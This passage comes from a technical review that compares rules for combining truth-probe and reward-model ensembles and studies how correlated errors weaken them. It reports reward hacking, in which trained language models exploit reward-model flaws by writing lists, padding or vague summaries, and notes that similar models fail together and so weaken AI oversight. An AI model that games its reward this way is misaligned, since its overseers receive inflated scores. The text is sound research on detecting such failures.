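The example assumes that the errors scatter around the true value. If four probes track common belief and one tracks truth, the mean will mostly follow common belief on a popular misconception, and adding more probes like the four will move it further from the truth. Averaging is better justified for reward models that all learn the same task from the same data.

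### Five pretrainings at three sizes

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

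The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, a language model summarizes Reddit posts. In the helpfulness task, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. In XSum/NLI, it summarizes news articles and has to stay consistent with the facts in them. Every ensemble had five members, which were either pretrained separately or fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model.

The researchers used the ensembles to pick the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 replies. They then used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the chosen response beat one from the language model without selection. The table gives these win rates in percent.

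| Rule | TL;DR, 3 billion, different pretrainings | TL;DR, 3 billion, same pretraining | TL;DR, 220 million, different pretrainings | Helpfulness, 3 billion, different pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 | 72.1 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 | 73.1 | 79.7 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 | 72.7 | 79.2 |
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3 | 85.3 | 68.5 | 77.9 |

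The mean usually scored at or near the top, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall. On TL;DR with the largest models, the minimum of five reward models scored 3.0 points higher than a single model, and the mean scored 1.7 points higher than the minimum. The gap between the two rules was larger on the helpfulness task, where the mean added 3.7 points over a single model and the minimum added only 1.3. With the smallest models and shared pretraining, the minimum scored 72.5% on that task, slightly below the 72.7% of an average single model.

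The cautious rules did lead on TL;DR at the smallest reward-model size, though by a point or less. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem at that size. The experiments of Coste and colleagues, which favored the minimum and the variance penalty under reinforcement learning, also used small reward models. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

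Whether the ensemble members shared a pretraining mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. With the mean, using different pretrainings instead of one raised the TL;DR win rate by 2.7 points. A related measurement may explain why. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average reward of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and reward models from other pretrainings gave them 2.35. Models that shared a pretraining therefore corrected less than half of the apparent excess.

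The judge was trained on the same data as the reward models and could make the same mistakes, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. Its judgments also favored the ensembles over single reward models on both tasks. For best-of-n on the helpfulness task, however, they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

A more serious limitation is that choosing among 64 samples is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of at most about 3.2. For reinforcement learning, which moves the language model much further, Eisenstein and colleagues give results for the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, but not for the minimum. None of the three rules led consistently. On the helpfulness task with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, for example, the judge's average reward was as follows:

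| Members | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Different pretrainings | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| Same pretraining | 0.04 | 0.24 |

A single reward model averaged −0.35. The direct evidence against using the minimum comes from best-of-n sampling, while Coste and colleagues found that the minimum had its clearest advantage over the mean under PPO.

*UMM-RM* reports a smaller test that includes the minimum. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, a single 1.1-billion-parameter reward model was right 44.6% of the time. Ensembles of four reached 55.0% with the mean, 54.8% with the minimum and 54.6% with the variance penalty. These differences are too small to separate the three rules. The ten-point gain over a single model fits the case for ensembles, but the single model did worse than chance, so ensembling would probably improve a competent model less.

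### Mistakes that no averaging removed

Ensembles could improve win rates without stopping reward hacking, in which the language model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for drastic changes that reinforcement learning had made to the outputs. They compared language models trained with single 770-million-parameter reward models to one trained with the mean score of five such reward models, each pretrained separately.

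On the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training on the ensemble, about half of the outputs were lists. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training greatly amplified both preferences.

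On XSum/NLI, rewarding factual consistency made the summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers. Ensembles helped little on this task. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led to the same simple strategy of writing very little. Of the three cases, this task is the closest to truth probing, because a vague statement is easier to get right than a precise one. Someone who picked statements by their truth scores could end up with vague, safe ones under any rule for combining the probes.

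These failures don't favor the minimum over the mean. If all five reward models overrate a padded summary, the minimum overrates it too. Lists may be an exception, because only three of the five single reward models led to outputs that were about half lists. The other two may have rewarded lists less, in which case taking the minimum might have reduced the number of lists. Eisenstein and colleagues show these statistics for the mean but not the minimum, so we can't tell from their experiment.

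### What the lowest score leaves out

The minimum ignores every score except the lowest, while the formula of Hahami and colleagues, −β × log[average of e^(−s/β)], uses all of them and gives a result between the mean and the minimum. For example, the scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.10. At β = 0.2, each high score contributes e^(−4), or about 0.018, and the low score contributes e^(−0.5), or about 0.607. The average of the five contributions is 0.136, so the formula gives −0.2 × log(0.136), or about 0.40. The low score accounts for 89% of the sum, but the other four still raise the result well above 0.10.

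At β = 0.05 the formula gives 0.18, while the variance penalty again drops below every member's score, to −0.12.

Changing how many scorers disagree with the lowest one shows the difference between the rules:

| Scores | Mean | Formula, β = 0.2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Four at 0.8, one at 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ninety-nine at 0.8, one at 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

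The minimum treats a statement that one probe in a hundred rejects the same as one that all hundred reject. If the other 99 probes are independent, this discards a great deal of evidence. But they might be near-copies of one mistaken probe. Duplicating a probe that scores 0.8 raises the mean and the formula's result without adding any evidence, while the minimum stays at 0.10. So the case for counting how many probes agree depends on how independent they are.

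Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula without an adversary who shifts weight to the lowest scores: β × log[average of e^(s/β)]. For the same five scores at β = 0.2, it gives 0.76, which is above the mean, so disagreement raises the score here. They describe this version as the optimal use of an uncertain reward model under one particular model of inference, if robustness is no concern. Lowering a score therefore requires some reason beyond uncertainty to guard against overestimates, such as a search that finds them or serious consequences from believing them.

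Lowering scores when ensemble members disagree also makes sense only if disagreement indicates error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward models' errors. Choosing new training examples by that uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. But the paper also cites Coste and colleagues' results as a reason not to treat the mean as the only correct rule.

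### Averaging weights instead of scores

Another way to average is to combine the models themselves. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. They then averaged the models' weights, parameter by parameter, to get a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than one member. The models need to share the same pretraining, because otherwise their weights don't correspond and the average is useless.

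On TL;DR, a language model trained on a reward model made by averaging the weights of six beat one trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by another language model. Training on averaged weights, even those of just two models, also reached higher control rewards, as measured by a separate and larger reward model, than training on the mean of two reward models' scores. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning on larger score ensembles because of the computation required. Averaging the weights of ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but did not raise the peak control reward.

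The paper explains the advantage with a simplified model in which each fine-tuning run learns to use a given feature with probability p. A run must learn the feature in two places, the layers that extract features and the final layer that scores them. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature an influence proportional to p. Averaging the weights means averaging in each place separately and then multiplying the two averages, so the influence is proportional to p². With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore has about 20 times the influence of one that 20% learn, compared with 4.5 times with score averaging.

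Averaging the reward models' weights should reduce the effect of quirks that only a few runs pick up, such as memorized labeling mistakes. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the score average. It was also more accurate on summaries from new sources, though by less than a percentage point. Neither method removes a mistake that nearly every run learns. If every reward model relies on length, they expect the weight average to do so too. They also note that a merged model provides no measure of disagreement, so nobody can use it to flag doubtful cases.

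For linear truth probes that read the same activations, averaging the weights θ and biases b gives exactly the average of the raw scores, because each raw score is θ · x + b. Here p can enter only once, so no p² term arises. The probes need matching signs before averaging, because a direction and its opposite average to zero.

Averaging before rather than after applying the logistic function σ can change the result. If two probes return final scores of 0.999 and 0.4, the mean is 0.70. Averaging their raw scores and then applying σ gives 0.96, because the confident probe dominates. Contrast-consistent search tends to produce extreme scores like 0.999, so averaging the final scores is safer for its probes.

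*UMM-RM* extends weight averaging. It copies parts of one network into eight experts, trains them together on preference data, and merges them into a single reward model. One expert is always active and has a fixed share of the merged weights, and a small calibration set determines the shares of the rest. With four or six of the other experts active during training, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores under PPO than ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty, and higher than a weight average of three reward models. Its gold scores still peaked and then fell. When the fixed share was 0.1 instead of the usual 0.75, the training reward climbed while the gold score dropped.

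Merging two related networks doesn't always improve on the original. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), averaging a fine-tuned image reward model with the model it came from improved neither its preference accuracy nor its visual understanding, although this is a different operation from merging several reward models.

### Neutral rules in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning supplied the strongest results for pessimism, and it also has a literature that questions it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied the simplest version of the problem. A learner has a fixed record of rewards from k options and must choose one. For each option with n recorded rewards, it computes

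average reward + α/√n

and picks the option with the highest result. A negative α is pessimistic, a positive one is optimistic, and α = 0 simply trusts the averages.

They measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. For any α within a range set by the usual confidence intervals, the largest possible regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any rule can achieve. Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all share this guarantee because the worst case depends on the option with the fewest records, which an optimistic rule may choose when it is terrible and a pessimistic rule may reject when it is excellent.

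Xiao and colleagues prove that any rule that performs well on one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best achievable on some other. Pessimism picks a good option when the data cover only good options, but it picks a bad one when the data cover all the bad options and no good ones. In the second case, optimism picks a good option that nobody tried.

This undermines the claim that pessimism is optimal in general, but it only weakly supports neutrality. The bound for the neutral rule is small only when the data cover a good option and everything worse than it, and the other two rules also do well then. Pessimism is also more often the better rule when there are more options. Suppose the data cover a random half of the options thoroughly and include one record of each of the others. Pessimism then has a better bound than optimism at least 50% of the time with two options, and at least 99.6%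 of the time with ten. In simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew.

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that offline learning can work without pessimism. They recorded everything that a standard agent, DQN, experienced while learning each of 60 Atari games, about 50 million steps per game. Their method, random ensemble mixture, keeps 200 value estimates. At each training step, it averages them using random weights that add up to 1, and trains this weighted average toward a target that uses the same weights. The agent acts on the plain mean of the estimates.

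On a scale where 100% is the fully trained original agent, the median scores were:

| Offline method | Median over 60 games |
|---|---|
| Random ensemble mixture | 123.8% |
| Ensemble with the mean in the target | 112.1% |
| Single network | 111.9% |
| Ensemble with separate targets | 111.0% |

Plain averaging did no better here than a single network, which is evidence against the idea that most of the benefit comes from just having an ensemble. Agarwal and colleagues think the random mixing helped by adding noise that made training more robust. Random mixing also did substantially better than using the minimum in the target in preliminary tests on five games.

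Much of this success comes from the data, which were collected at every stage of an agent's learning. They include bad actions as well as good ones, so training can lower the value estimates for the bad ones. A random tenth of the data was still enough to match the original agent on most of the five games tested, but performance collapsed with 1%.

A more recent method is deliberately neutral. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of 100 models of the environment, treat them as equally likely to be right, and train an agent to do well on average across them. The agent remembers what has happened so far, so it can work out during use which model fits.

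An example with two slot machines illustrates the benefit. The data show that the first machine pays out half the time, but include nothing about the second. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first. The neutral agent tries the second for a while, then settles on whichever seems better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse but gains a lot if that machine is better.

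On 12 robot-control datasets the neutral method averaged 80.1, close to the 83.6 of the best pessimistic method. Adding a penalty to the neutral method changed its average as follows:

| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |

Mild caution made no difference on average, and heavy caution greatly reduced performance, but the effects varied widely between datasets. On the medium hopper data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across the study's 33 datasets, the neutral method was among the best on 10 of the 18 with poor data or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. On robot mazes, the neutral method averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best pessimistic method of the same general type.

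Ni and colleagues also accounted for uncertainty. Their method stops an imagined sequence of actions once the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. The equivalent for truth probes is to report the mean, but abstain when the probes disagree too much. The slot-machine agent's main advantage is that it can try the unknown option and learn from the result. A reader of probe scores has this advantage only if someone can check the doubtful statements.

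### When one false assurance is very costly

Defenders of the minimum can reply that nearly all these comparisons measure the wrong thing. Win rates, accuracies and average scores count every error equally. Someone using a truth score to decide whether a reactor is safe to restart cares mostly about the rare false statement that gets a high score. In the earlier example, requiring probes A, B and C to agree missed many true statements, but it was still better than using A alone if accepting one false statement was worse than missing 12 true ones.

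Supporters of averaging can answer that readers should account for the harm of a false assurance when they set the threshold for accepting a statement. If the mean is a well-calibrated probability and a false assurance is k times as bad as a missed truth, the reader should accept a statement when the mean exceeds k/(k + 1). For k = 99, that threshold is 0.99. The score remains an estimate of the probability that the statement is true, and each reader can choose a threshold that suits the decision.

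That answer works only if the mean is calibrated, and calibration is hardest to check on statements whose truth nobody knows. Without calibration, a threshold on the mean can match the minimum's guarantee only by rejecting more statements. Suppose one of five probes tracks truth, but nobody knows which. To be sure that this probe's score is at least 0.8, a reader can require a minimum of 0.8 or a mean of 0.96. The mean has to be that high because the other four probes might all score 1. A statement that all five probes score at 0.9 would therefore be accepted using the minimum but rejected using the mean. With a hundred probes, the mean would have to reach 0.998.

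Decision theory offers some support for the cautious side. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Gilboa and Schmeidler that people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, will choose whatever has the best worst-case expected value. Pessimism is therefore a coherent policy, but nobody has to share those preferences.

Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism using a measure that divides a rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value from the data. By that measure, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of optimal on every problem, while neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse.

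*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives two practical examples, choosing medical treatments that have scientific evidence behind them and keeping self-driving cars from maneuvers that haven't been tested enough in the training data. In both cases, a cautious system has a sensible fallback, such as an established treatment or a familiar maneuver. For a truth report, the fallback is to say that the answer is unknown and, where possible, have someone check.

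## Whether ensemble members share their errors

Taking the minimum and averaging can each correct errors only if ensemble members make at least partly different mistakes. If every member makes the same mistake on a statement, no way of combining their scores will correct it. The choice between combining rules therefore matters less than how much truth probes share their errors.

### Common and private errors

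Each member's score can be split into three parts:

sᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

Here q is the score a perfect probe would give, c is an error common to all members, and uᵢ is member i's private error. Suppose each member's total error has standard deviation σ, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The common error then has variance ρσ², and each private error has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

The common error passes through every rule unchanged. If all the scores are 0.3 too high, so are their mean, median and minimum. The rules differ only in how they treat private errors. For five members with normally distributed errors:

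mean − expected minimum = 1.163 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

variance of the mean = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/5]

| Correlation ρ | Minimum lies below the mean by | Variance of the mean | Variance of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16σ | 0.20σ² | 0.45σ² |
| 0.4 | 0.90σ | 0.52σ² | 0.67σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.37σ | 0.92σ² | 0.94σ² |

The more strongly the members' errors are correlated, the less it matters whether someone uses the minimum or the mean. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9 and a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, a false statement with a mean score of 0.90 has a minimum of about 0.86. Someone who accepts scores above 0.8 will accept it using either the minimum or the mean. Averaging also does little to reduce the error, because the mean varies almost as much as a single score.

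Disagreement between members reflects only their private errors, so it can't reveal an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that the scores alone can never reveal a shared error, because adding any amount to the true value q and subtracting it from the shared error c leaves every score the same. If five probes all return 0.9, the statement may be true, or it may be false and the probes may share a large error.

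Finding the common error takes outside information, such as labels, and labels have errors too. The same paper shows that independent noise in the reference scores looks exactly like an error common to all members, so it makes ρ seem too high. With truth probes, ρ could instead seem too low, because the people who write the labels may believe a falsehood that the probes score highly. They would then label it true, and the shared error would look like a correct answer.

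### Why members agree far from their training data

Ensemble members may make the same errors on unfamiliar inputs, so their disagreement won't always show where scores are unreliable. One reason is that members trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut, such as detecting common belief instead of truth. The members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles shared a preference for longer summaries, and training amplified it.

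Linear probes have a further problem. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution, so changing the random seed produces the same probe again. That solution is also a weighted sum of the training activations:

θ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

If part of a new statement's activations lies at right angles to all the training activations, its product with θ is zero, so it does not affect the probe's output. The same is true of every probe fitted this way to any subset of the same data, so that part cannot make the probes disagree, however unfamiliar it is. Probes that start from random weights may keep some of that randomness and disagree there, but this disagreement is noise and does not indicate which probe is right.

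Reward models are more flexible than linear probes, but the members of an ensemble often start from one pretrained network and stay close to it. Gleave and Irving reported an early negative result with such an ensemble in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each whole network on a different random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries.

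Using disagreement among ensemble members to choose which comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing at random. To find out why, the researchers trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from that model, so they could measure the error on every comparison exactly.

Gleave and Irving found that the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement did not reliably show which individual predictions to distrust. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, but they did not pretrain several models to test this. Eisenstein and colleagues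 later did, and found that separate pretraining helped.

Reward heads built on one network can still disagree substantially. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on a shared base model. Each has about 2,000 trainable parameters, so they are similar to truth probes. On four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten rewards for a response averaged more than 4. Some of this variance may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a head's rewards for a prompt doesn't change its preference-training loss. Even real disagreement shows only that the heads have some errors they don't share, and they could also share a large error.

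### Language models that fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

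Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Using more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder for an ensemble to catch.

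A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent members:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the equivalent above 2.6. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when given the correct answers.

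Kohli's data also show the performance of a unanimity rule, which is the closest equivalent to the minimum. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 9% of the 319. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Still, that error rate is much lower than the best single model's 28%, partly because the rule answers only the easier items. Some of the "errors" are also probably reasonable, because people disagreed about many of these items too.

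*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, and concludes that polling models doesn't help. But on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, so all 15 could have shared a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Correlated errors lowered the majority vote's accuracy, but one dissenting model would usually have been enough to prevent a false assurance.

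How well the minimum rule works depends most on how often all the probes accept the same false statement, and correlations between pairs don't determine this. Suppose each of three probes accepts half of the false statements and each pair accepts a quarter of them together, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three probes might still accept the same quarter of the false statements, or they might never all accept the same one.

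*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures the gap on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Even moderate correlation between members' errors makes unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated a panel that would be unanimously wrong on one item in 20 million if its members' errors were independent. The panel was unanimously wrong on about one item in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2, and about one in 66 at 0.5.

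A single average correlation can also hide differences between kinds of items. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that the errors of some highly correlated pairs of models depended on each other more when the item under review was bad than when it was good, especially on questions of fact and truthfulness. For probes, this is a reason to measure the correlation separately on false statements, since errors on those can produce false assurance.

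Errors can be even more alike when models give scores on a continuous scale. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

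For reward models, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* estimates that four models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. It measured their errors against another learned reward model, whose own errors may have made this figure too low. The paper also compared combination rules by having five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12, and the best single reward model for 9. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean, as the formulas above predict for members that share most of their errors.

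### What probes on one network share

Those studies compared separate networks, many of them from different companies. Truth probes usually read the activations of one network, so they have another source of shared error. If the network has learned a falsehood, or never learned a fact, every probe that reads it is likely to be wrong.

Probes are also similar partly because of the choices people make when training them. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested about 1,500 probes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using every combination of 8 training methods, 18 datasets and 10 layers. It compared each probe's accuracy on each other dataset with that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes averaged more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy. The probe that generalised best, a difference of means trained on a topic-classification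 dataset, averaged 92.8% of it.

This measure can give weak probes high scores. On a dataset where the best probe is right 60% of the time, guessing between two answers would reach 83% of that probe's accuracy. A more relevant result for ensembles is that the datasets clustered by the paper they came from. Datasets from one paper tend to share a prompt format, so probes trained on them may pick up the same quirks of wording and be less diverse than they appear.

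Training probes with different methods seems to add little diversity in stronger models. Bao and colleagues compared logistic regression, a small neural network, a difference of means and a support vector machine. From the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model upward, the four performed almost equally well on negated statements. They could still have failed on different statements, but their similar performance on the same activations gives little reason to expect that.

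Training data make a larger difference. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on that dataset but 54% on others, where guessing gives 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%, and about ten examples per dataset were enough.

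Probes trained on separate narrow datasets may make different errors, but many will be barely better than chance on a new topic, so taking the minimum will reject most true statements. Training all the probes on the same broad collection will make them more accurate, but their remaining errors will probably be more similar.

### Similar directions and shared errors

It is tempting to judge diversity by comparing the probes' directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found mostly low cosine similarities between directions from different tasks, which might suggest independent errors. But the correlation between two probes' raw scores also depends on how the activations vary:

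correlation = θ₁ᵀSθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀSθ₁ × θ₂ᵀSθ₂)

S is the covariance matrix of the activations over some set of statements. Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because both depend almost entirely on the first activation. If the variances are instead 1 and 100, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but their scores have a correlation of −0.83.

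Two probes' scores can also correlate highly because both probes are right. To isolate the errors, a researcher could apply the formula to false statements only, or count how often two probes accept the same false statement. Both methods need labels but no new training. The comparisons by Bao and colleagues, by Liu and colleagues and in *How well do truth probes generalise?* measure how well each probe transfers, not whether two probes fail on the same statements.

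The Alice experiment of Farquhar and colleagues comes closer to testing whether probes share their errors. Some of its label-free probes picked out the character Alice's wrong answer and others the right one, so the error was not common to all of them, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. An ensemble with both kinds of probe would have given a low minimum to both answers.

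### Distance from familiar data

Making the members differ more, as An and colleagues did with the gradients of their Q-functions, can help only with errors the members don't share. Another remedy is to measure how far an input lies from the training data instead of relying on disagreement. A large distance is a warning even if all the members agree.

*From Curiosity to Caution* does this with a single reward model and best-of-n sampling. The method has three steps:

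1. Take the activations T(x, y) from one layer of the reward model for ordinary responses y to prompts x.
2. Train a small second network, P, to predict those activations from the same text. This takes no labels.
3. Score each new response as r(x, y) − λ × ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖², where r is the reward and the second term is the squared prediction error.

The second network predicts well on responses like those it trained on and badly on unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The researchers trained it on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct choices at n = 512, with the best result at any n in brackets.

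| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Both | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented nearly all of the damage from overoptimization. On the two harder benchmarks, the reward model had become so misleading that the best choice was to ignore it and pick the most familiar-looking answer.

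The second network's prediction target matters a lot. When the network learned to predict a random network's activations instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Making the second network more powerful also made results slightly worse, because it predicted unusual responses too well.

Part of the gain seems to come from format. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The answer that the penalty ranked first was short, correct and properly formatted. This is useful for choosing answers to mathematics problems, but it is not evidence that unfamiliarity indicates falsehood in general.

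The paper's theoretical argument has a similar limit. It does not cover errors on familiar inputs, because it assumes that the reward model is exactly right on familiar features and wrong only on unfamiliar ones. Under this and other assumptions, the advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n).

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a more traditional measure, the Mahalanobis distance:

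D² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is a compressed representation of the response inside the reward model, and μ and S are the mean and covariance of z over responses from the language model before reinforcement learning. Like the uncertainty estimate U, D² gives more weight to deviations in directions where these ordinary responses vary little. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers. If z is normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, so a developer can flag any response with a distance that, for example, fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary responses would reach. Miao and colleagues also subtract a penalty based on this distance from the reward during training.

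### A distance check for truth probes

For truth probes, z would be the activations that the probes already take as input, and μ and S would come from the statements used to train them. With thousands of activations and perhaps a thousand statements, S has no inverse, so a researcher would first have to add a small constant to its diagonal or reduce the number of dimensions. After inverting S, the researcher would need only one calculation per statement for the whole ensemble.

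This check would detect the components that regularized linear probes ignore, where agreement between probes is least informative. It would also raise false alarms, because a statement in another language or on a new topic may be far from the training data in ways unrelated to truth, and a good probe might still score it correctly.

A large distance means that a statement is unfamiliar, which makes its truth score less reliable in both directions, so it is better to widen the reported interval or abstain than to lower the score. A distance penalty would lower the scores of a statement and its negation alike. The penalty alone did very well at choosing mathematics answers, but it could not tell "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain", because the two are about equally familiar.

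Researchers could repeat Gleave and Irving's test on truth probes by training the probes on some topics, holding out others that have reliable labels, and checking whether distance or disagreement better predicts the probes' errors on the held-out topics. In the reward-model comparison described earlier, a distance-based estimate tracked errors more closely than a small ensemble did.

Distance from the training data offers little protection against popular misconceptions. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has the same form as thousands of ordinary training statements, so its activations may closely resemble theirs. If the probes track common belief, they can all score it highly. Detecting this shared error requires labelled statements on which truth and common belief differ.

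## Whether anything selects for the probes' errors

For errors that the probes don't share, the choice between the minimum and the mean depends on how the reader came across the statement. If someone picked it because its score was high, the score is probably too high. Developers nearly always use reward models and Q-functions to pick high-scoring outputs or actions, but someone who only reads a probe usually doesn't pick statements by their scores.

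### The optimizer's curse

In decision analysis, people estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average disappoint, even if every estimate is right on average. The argument is short:

1. The highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the average estimate of any single option.
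2. One of those options is truly the best, and its estimate is right on average. The highest estimate therefore averages at least the best true value.
3. No option is worth more than the best one, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least its true value.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate averages 0.85, the same bias as for the three equal actions in the Q-learning example. This overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because errors then decide the choice less often. It averages 0.54 when neighboring true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error in their paper. The chance of choosing the best option is 33% when the three are equal, 73%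 when they are 1 apart and 98% when they are 3 apart.

The curse arises only when someone chooses based on the estimates, so it doesn't affect someone who decides to check a particular statement and then looks at its score. The strongest results for pessimism come from offline reinforcement learning, which makes such a choice at every update. They are therefore weak evidence for using the minimum in a passive report.

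### The best of 100 statements

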